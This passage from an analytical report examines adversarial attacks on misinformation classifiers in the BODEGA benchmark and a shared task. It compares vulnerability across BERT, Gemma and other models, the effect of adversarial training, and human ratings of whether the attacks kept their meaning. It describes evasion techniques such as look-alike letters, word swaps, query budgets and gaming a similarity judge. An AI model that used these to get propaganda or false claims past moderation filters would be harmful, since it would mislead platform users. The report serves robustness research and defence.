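XARELLO is therefore a realistic model of an attacker who has a copy of the filter or has already collected a very large number of its decisions, but a poor model of someone with only a few accounts.

XARELLO's high success rates also include some damaged texts. When attacking the BERT propaganda classifier, it often replaced parts of words, turning "vocations" into "vassations" and "worsen" into "badn". It also changed "that type of injustice" to "that type of work", which removes the emotive word and perhaps the propaganda technique with it. The 91% for propaganda against BERT therefore probably overstates how much propaganda got through.

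### Are larger models easier to fool?

The BODEGA paper concludes that classifiers based on newer, larger language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors. Attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The paper suggests that smaller models may be a better choice where attacks are likely.

The table compares that paper's best scores for targeted attacks that had no query limit to the best scores in the TREPAT study, where the attacks were apparently untargeted.

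| Task and limit | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news, no limit | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Hyperpartisan news, 50 queries | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Propaganda, no limit | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Propaganda, 50 queries | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fact checking, no limit | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fact checking, 50 queries | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
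| Rumours, no limit | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Rumours, 50 queries | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The smallest model, the BiLSTM, is the easiest to attack in every row, so vulnerability doesn't simply grow with size. The claim can apply only to the three pretrained models. The 27% is the rise on fact checking from 0.41 for BERT to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, and the rises on propaganda and rumours are smaller. On hyperpartisan news, the score falls from 0.57 to 0.31, a larger change than any of the rises, and the attack on Gemma 7B also takes about three times as many queries.

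The best score comes from a single method, so it can hide how the others perform. On fact checking, five of the eight methods score lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT, but the best score is higher against Gemma 7B because BERT-ATTACK, the strongest method, is one of the three exceptions. Across all four tasks, scores are higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT in 14 of the 32 comparisons, lower in 16 and equal in two. By this count, neither model is more vulnerable overall.

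The type of edit has a clearer effect. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, scores lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT on all four tasks. On fact checking, it scores 0.22 against BERT and 0.02 against Gemma 7B. A platform expecting mostly misspellings would do better with Gemma 7B, while one expecting word replacements in claims might prefer BERT.

With 50 queries, the order on fact checking reverses, and both Gemma models are harder to attack than BERT. The attack method and the query limit must account for the reversal, because the tasks and types of victim are the same. Targeting doesn't explain it, since Gemma 7B was also easier to attack than BERT in BODEGA's untargeted tests (0.58 compared with 0.53).

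XARELLO's results give the claim more support. Its targeted scores are higher against Gemma 2B than against BERT on all four tasks, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.49. *Know Thine Enemy* calls Gemma the most vulnerable of its victims, but its averages show that the BiLSTM is slightly more vulnerable, at 0.66. The paper didn't test Gemma 7B.

These differences may also have causes other than size. To save computing power, Przybyła's team trained the Gemma models, but not BERT, with QLoRA, which stores a model's weights at reduced precision and trains only a small number of added ones. The models also differ in design, since Gemma is built to generate text and BERT to fill in missing words. *Know Thine Enemy* suggests that the training sets may have been too small for a network of Gemma's size. A fair test of size would compare several models from one family, all trained in the same way. The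 two Gemma models come closest to this, and the larger one is more vulnerable on fact checking and rumours but less vulnerable on propaganda and news.

Gemma was new in 2024, and neither the TREPAT study nor the 2025 BeamAttack study attacked a later language model. The gap between Llama 3 and Gemma 7B on the FactEval benchmark suggests that language models can differ a good deal in how easy they are to attack. Both are much less capable than the models of 2026, and BODEGA's results can't show whether a current model used as a credibility classifier would be easier or harder to attack than BERT.

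### A classifier trained on attacks

Adversarial training is a common defence in which developers add successful attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data. The shared task's RoBERTa was trained first on the normal data alone, then with examples from BERT-ATTACK added. The teams learned about this classifier only a week before the deadline.

The table compares BODEGA scores against this RoBERTa with those against the ordinary BERT classifier. "Best entry" is the highest score of any team.

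| Task | BERT-ATTACK on BERT | BERT-ATTACK on RoBERTa | Best entry on BERT | Best entry on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Propaganda | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Rumours | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK's score fell by more than half after adversarial training with that same method, while the best entry's score fell much less. On fact checking, the training seems to have given no protection against BERT-ATTACK, although this task has by far the most training data.

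The results for other attacks are mixed. On fact checking, SINAI's look-alike characters changed 97% of BERT's verdicts but only 50% of RoBERTa's. On hyperpartisan news, the same team changed 41% of RoBERTa's verdicts and 27% of BERT's.

Even when an attack still changed the verdicts, it often had to damage the text more. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, the attack changed 98% of BERT's verdicts on propaganda and 97% of RoBERTa's. But its semantic score fell from 0.77 against BERT to 0.55 against RoBERTa, and its BODEGA score fell from 0.69 to 0.45. Judged only by the share of changed verdicts, RoBERTa would seem no more robust than BERT.

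Attacks on RoBERTa also tended to take more queries. BERT-ATTACK's average rose from 648 to 1,782 on news, and TextTrojaners' average rose from 4,097 to 10,287 on propaganda. On fact checking, however, TextTrojaners' average fell from 1,391 to 499.

The organisers didn't test a RoBERTa model without adversarial training, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the training from the differences between RoBERTa and BERT. The comparisons also had no query limit. If adversarial training mainly makes successful edits harder to find, it should help a platform more when attackers have only 50 tries, but the TREPAT study didn't attack the adversarially trained RoBERTa.

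## Do human readers agree that the attacks succeeded?

BODEGA measures similarity automatically, so researchers have also read some of the modified texts to check whether they kept their meaning. The results vary by task and kind of edit. In the propaganda sentences they checked, the meaning was almost unchanged, but in fact checking, people rejected the attacks with the highest BODEGA scores most often.

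### The best of BERT-ATTACK

The table brings together the manual checks by Przybyła and colleagues of BERT-ATTACK's 20 highest-scoring examples against the BiLSTM on each task.

| Kind of change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in meaning (synonyms) | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Single characters | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
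| Change only in sentences that aren't crucial | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They count only the large changes as failures. That leaves 66 successes out of 80 (82.5%), which they take as confirmation of the high BODEGA scores. But 13 of the 14 failures are in the fact-checking and rumour tasks.

These figures are probably close to a best case, because the 20 examples are the top 5–6% of BERT-ATTACK's successes on each task. The researchers also did the sorting themselves and report no measure of agreement between raters.

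The categories describe the edit, not how a reader would react to it. Przybyła and colleagues call the character edits "likely imperceptible", but one of them replaced a comma with a question mark in the passage about Sabbir Khan. A careful reader could easily see a question mark in the middle of a sentence. The grammatical edits include "their attempt to explained it away", which most readers would notice. Later in the paper, the researchers write that people could easily notice the manipulation in many adversarial examples.

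### Six hundred fact-checking examples

For a larger check in the 2024 shared task, Przybyła and colleagues drew 100 successful examples at random from each of the six teams' attacks on the RoBERTa fact-checking classifier. They chose fact checking as a hard test because even a small edit there can change the meaning and the correct label. People read these 600 texts, all from one of the 15 combinations of task and victim classifier. That is about 1% as many as the 53,544 modified texts scored automatically, which included those from two older attack methods.

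Six participants and six organisers did the rating. One participant and one organiser read each pair of original and modified texts, with the differences highlighted, and chose one of three labels:

- Meaning preserved: the meaning, context and intent are essentially the same.
- Meaning changed: there is a noticeable difference, such as a new name, year or place.
- No sense: the modified text doesn't make any sense.

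Each rater also gave a confidence score from 1 to 5. If the two raters disagreed, another organiser gave a third rating. If all three ratings differed, the one with the highest confidence score decided the label.

The first two raters agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. If they used the three labels about as often as the final results suggest, they agreed on roughly 70–76% of the pairs. This much disagreement could hide small differences between teams, but it can't explain the differences in the table below.

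The table shows the ratings beside the automatic scores for the same task and victim. The last column estimates how often an attack both changed the verdict and preserved the meaning. It multiplies the share of changed verdicts by the share of rated examples that kept their meaning.

| Team | BODEGA score | Verdicts changed | Semantic score | Successes that kept their meaning | All texts: verdict changed, meaning kept |
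|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking is nearly the reverse of the BODEGA ranking. TurQUaz is third and Palöri fourth in both, but the top two teams in one ranking are the bottom two in the other. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones, is about −0.94.

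The official leaderboard averages the BODEGA scores over all 15 combinations, and its order is almost the same as in the table. OpenFact won with 0.75, followed by TextTrojaners (0.71), TurQUaz (0.49), Palöri (0.48), MMU_NLP (0.38) and SINAI (0.35). The raters accepted examples from MMU_NLP and SINAI most often, but both teams scored below BERT-ATTACK (0.43), which was published in 2020 and is one of the older methods the organisers included for comparison.

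### Why the winner changes

TextTrojaners has the best BODEGA score, SINAI has the best human ratings, and MMU_NLP comes first when the ratings are combined with the share of changed verdicts.

The BODEGA score depends mostly on the share of changed verdicts here, because the other two factors vary much less. TextTrojaners changed twice as many verdicts as SINAI, and its semantic score was only about 6% lower. But the raters judged TextTrojaners examples 14 times less likely to keep their meaning.

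The semantic score is the weak part of the BODEGA score. Its ranking of the six teams is almost unrelated to the human ranking (rank correlation of about 0.09). MMU_NLP's examples scored lower on semantic score than TextTrojaners', although the raters accepted 96% of MMU_NLP's examples and only 7% of TextTrojaners'.

The organisers' manual ranking has the opposite flaw, because it uses only the share of successful examples that kept their meaning. A team that changed very few verdicts could still come first. SINAI came first although its attack failed on half of the texts. It drops to third in the last column of the table, which includes these failures.

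MMU_NLP's lead over TurQUaz in that column is too small to mean much. With 100 rated examples, TurQUaz's true share could plausibly be between about 52% and 71%. The gap between the top three teams and the other three is far too large to be due to chance.

An attacker with a limited number of queries would do best with SINAI's method. It used an average of 43 queries per text, which comes to about 87 for each example that changed the classifier's verdict and preserved the text's meaning. The figure is about 146 for TurQUaz, 308 for MMU_NLP and 7,100 for TextTrojaners.

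The near-perfect reversal also depends on which classifier was attacked. Against the BiLSTM and BERT, SINAI had the highest fact-checking BODEGA score of all the teams, because it changed 98% and 97% of the verdicts. Nobody rated the examples from those attacks, but if the ratings were the same as for RoBERTa, their rank correlation with the BODEGA scores would be about 0.14 for the BiLSTM and −0.03 for BERT. About 97% and 96% of SINAI's examples would both change the verdict and keep their meaning, well ahead of the other teams.

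On fact checking, the BODEGA score seems to be a poor guide to whether people would accept that an attack preserved the meaning. But it would be too strong to say that the score ranks attacks in reverse order.

### Names, dates and look-alike letters

The raters rejected most of the examples from the three teams that replace whole words. The organisers found that OpenFact's program had often changed key information such as times and places. In a short claim, this information is usually the whole point, as with the film whose year changed from 1986 to 1987. The rating instructions list such edits as typical changes of meaning.

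*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that raters judged 63% of TextTrojaners' examples to have changed in meaning and another 30% to make no sense. The program's replacement words only have to fit the context, so they can be antonyms of the originals. The team suspects that deleted words caused many of the nonsensical texts.

In one example, the program changed "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants" in a claim about the band Rage Against the Machine. It chooses the changes that most affect the victim's scores, whether or not the result makes sense. Across all five tasks, it produced 6,503 successful examples and introduced the word "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. The team suggests that "facts" may make a text look factual to the classifier and that "advertisement" may make it look commercial. If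 so, the program is adding cues for the classifier rather than rewording the message.

The team proposes making the texts more fluent by restricting replacements that change a word's part of speech, such as replacing a verb with a noun. This could prevent some ungrammatical sentences, but the program could still replace one year or city with another.

SINAI's edits avoid this problem because they leave the words recognisable. The team replaces letters with homoglyphs, characters that look similar, such as the digit 1 for the letter "l". A person still reads "fi1m" as "film", but the classifier receives an unfamiliar string. MMU_NLP uses both look-alike letters and word replacements, and Przybyła and colleagues report that its character edits seemed more effective.

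TurQUaz also uses look-alike letters, but it splits words with spaces as well. The organisers blame these splits for its lower rating. A split can change the meaning of a text or make it so hard to read that it no longer makes sense.

Przybyła and colleagues suggest that annotators can miss look-alike letters. The ratings don't show this, because the raters saw every difference highlighted and had to judge only the meaning. A rater who found "fi1m" odd would still have had to choose "meaning preserved". The 99% figure is good evidence that people can understand SINAI's texts, but not that they would overlook the edits.

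Look-alike letters may also be easier to defend against than replaced words. A platform could convert unusual characters into ordinary letters before classifying the text. This should undo many of SINAI's edits, but it would not reverse a changed year.

The low ratings for OpenFact and TextTrojaners on fact checking don't necessarily apply to the other tasks. These two leading teams may preserve meaning much better on news, since 19 of BERT-ATTACK's 20 best news examples passed the earlier manual check. But nobody has rated the two teams' news examples.

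### Comparing two attacks side by side

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* asked people to choose between two attacks. The researchers compared TREPAT, their own program, with the older method that had done best on the same task and victim classifier with a limit of 50 queries. They randomly chose 20% of the texts on which both methods succeeded, which gave 350 comparisons: 165 propaganda sentences, 100 fact-checking pairs, 41 rumour threads and 44 news articles.

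The raters were two linguists, one a native speaker of English and the other with certified proficiency. They saw the original text and both modified versions, with the changes highlighted, but weren't told which method had produced which version. For each comparison, they chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural. They could answer "both" or "neither", but were encouraged to choose one version even if the difference was small.

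The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT, leaving out the cases without a clear choice.

| Question | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version better preserves the meaning? | 75% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| Which version sounds more natural? | 59% | 53% | 40% | 52% |

When both linguists rated the same text and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. According to the instructions, one rater had 199 texts. If the other had as many, they both rated only about 48 of the same texts. With so few, the 63% could easily be due to chance. The preference for TREPAT on meaning is much better supported than any of the differences in naturalness.

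Sounding natural and preserving meaning can conflict. In an example from the instructions, the original text mentions people who want to "destroy" Israel. Changing the word to "save" sounds natural but reverses the meaning, while "knock" is clumsy but closer to the original. The same conflict may explain why the linguists found the older methods more natural on fact checking. For the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, TREPAT produced "an american 1986 american movie", which is awkward but true, whereas BERT-ATTACK produced a fluent sentence with the wrong year.

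A rater's preference for one version also doesn't show that it kept its meaning. In one fact-checking pair, the claim is that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence is that the team selected him in the 2011 draft. TREPAT replaced part of the evidence with a second mention of the draft, which removed the team's name. BERT-ATTACK changed the team's name in the claim to "special francisco 49ers". Both versions damage the pair, but one of them is still recorded as the preferred one unless the rater answers "neither".

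TREPAT's 66% on fact checking can't be compared with the shared task's 62% for TurQUaz, because TurQUaz's figure is the share of examples that kept their meaning, while TREPAT's measures only how often it did better than another attack. People would have to rate each of TREPAT's examples on its own to learn how many succeeded.

### What the raters were not asked

None of the raters had to decide whether the credibility label still applied. In BODEGA's manual check, the researchers considered the label when they separated small changes of meaning from large ones, but they didn't relabel the texts. Raters in the shared task judged only meaning. In the TREPAT comparison, the linguists were told not to assess credibility, but to treat a changed fact as more serious in fact checking than in a news article.

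An edit can change a claim's meaning without changing its label. Replacing "Jamaica" with "Iceland" in the claim about David Bowie, for example, changes the meaning, but the claim is still refuted. In the shared task instructions' example of a changed meaning, the label changes too. An edit turns the claim that Carol Danvers, a Marvel character, "is a real person" into the claim that she "is a fictional person", and the evidence refutes the first claim and fits the second.

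The share of adversarial examples with a valid label may therefore be higher than the share that kept their meaning. If half of the TextTrojaners examples with a changed meaning began as refuted claims, and all of these stayed refuted, almost 40% of the team's examples would have a valid label, compared with the 7% that kept their meaning.

The studies also didn't test whether a reader would notice the edits. The raters in the shared task and the TREPAT study knew that a program had altered the text, and they could see where. People on a platform see only the altered version, with nothing highlighted, so they may miss a small edit that a rater would see. They may also be put off by strange letters in a text that a rater marks as "meaning preserved".

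The TREPAT study comes closest to asking about trust. Its instructions describe an inauthentic text as one that seems manipulated, fake or unnatural, where "you wouldn't trust the information". But the linguists only chose which of two versions seemed more authentic, so the results don't show whether they trusted either. None of the three studies tested whether the altered text would persuade anyone.

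Le and colleagues came closer to testing whether readers notice an attack when they asked people to tell generated comments from human ones. But a fluent new comment may be harder to spot than a sentence with one strange word.

A better test would show the original text to one group of readers and the altered text to another, without mentioning an attack. Both groups would say what the text claims, whether anything looks odd, and whether they believe it. The difference between their answers would show how much of the message and its credibility the edit removed.

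Whether people notice the changes also matters for moderation. Przybyła and colleagues recommend that platforms use classifiers to decide what human moderators look at first, rather than to make final decisions, partly because people can spot many of the manipulations. This would help with texts that still reach a moderator. But a successful attack lowers the classifier's score and may move the text so far down the queue that no moderator sees it.

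### Could a language model do the rating?

Human rating is slow. The shared task asked each participant to spend about an hour on 100 pairs. At that rate, two ratings for each of the 53,544 modified texts would take about 1,070 hours, not counting the time needed to resolve disagreements. This is a strong reason to use language models as judges of meaning, as Bethany and Chiang and *From Insight to Exploit* already do.

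Researchers can test such judges on the shared task's 600 rated pairs, which Przybyła and colleagues published partly to help others develop and evaluate measures of similarity. A good judge should at least detect that SINAI's examples keep their meaning far more often than OpenFact's, which BLEURT largely fails to do. A judge's agreement with people on individual pairs would be harder to interpret, because the human raters often disagreed with each other.

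Good results on these pairs wouldn't be enough for all four tasks. A model that reliably detects a changed year might still accept a propaganda sentence in which a polite word has replaced an insult. Each task would need its own human ratings and question for the judge, such as whether the sentence still uses a propaganda technique.

An attacker could also exploit the judge by using it to choose among successful versions, as TextTrojaners did with BLEURT. Researchers should therefore use a different judge for the final count and have people check a sample.

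Judging whether an edited text keeps its label is also probably harder for a model than judging whether it keeps its meaning. To decide whether the evidence still refutes an edited claim, the model has to do the same task as the classifier under attack, and it may make the same mistakes. If it could do this task reliably, a platform could use it as the filter. To compare meanings, the model can use the original text, which a platform's classifier normally doesn't have.
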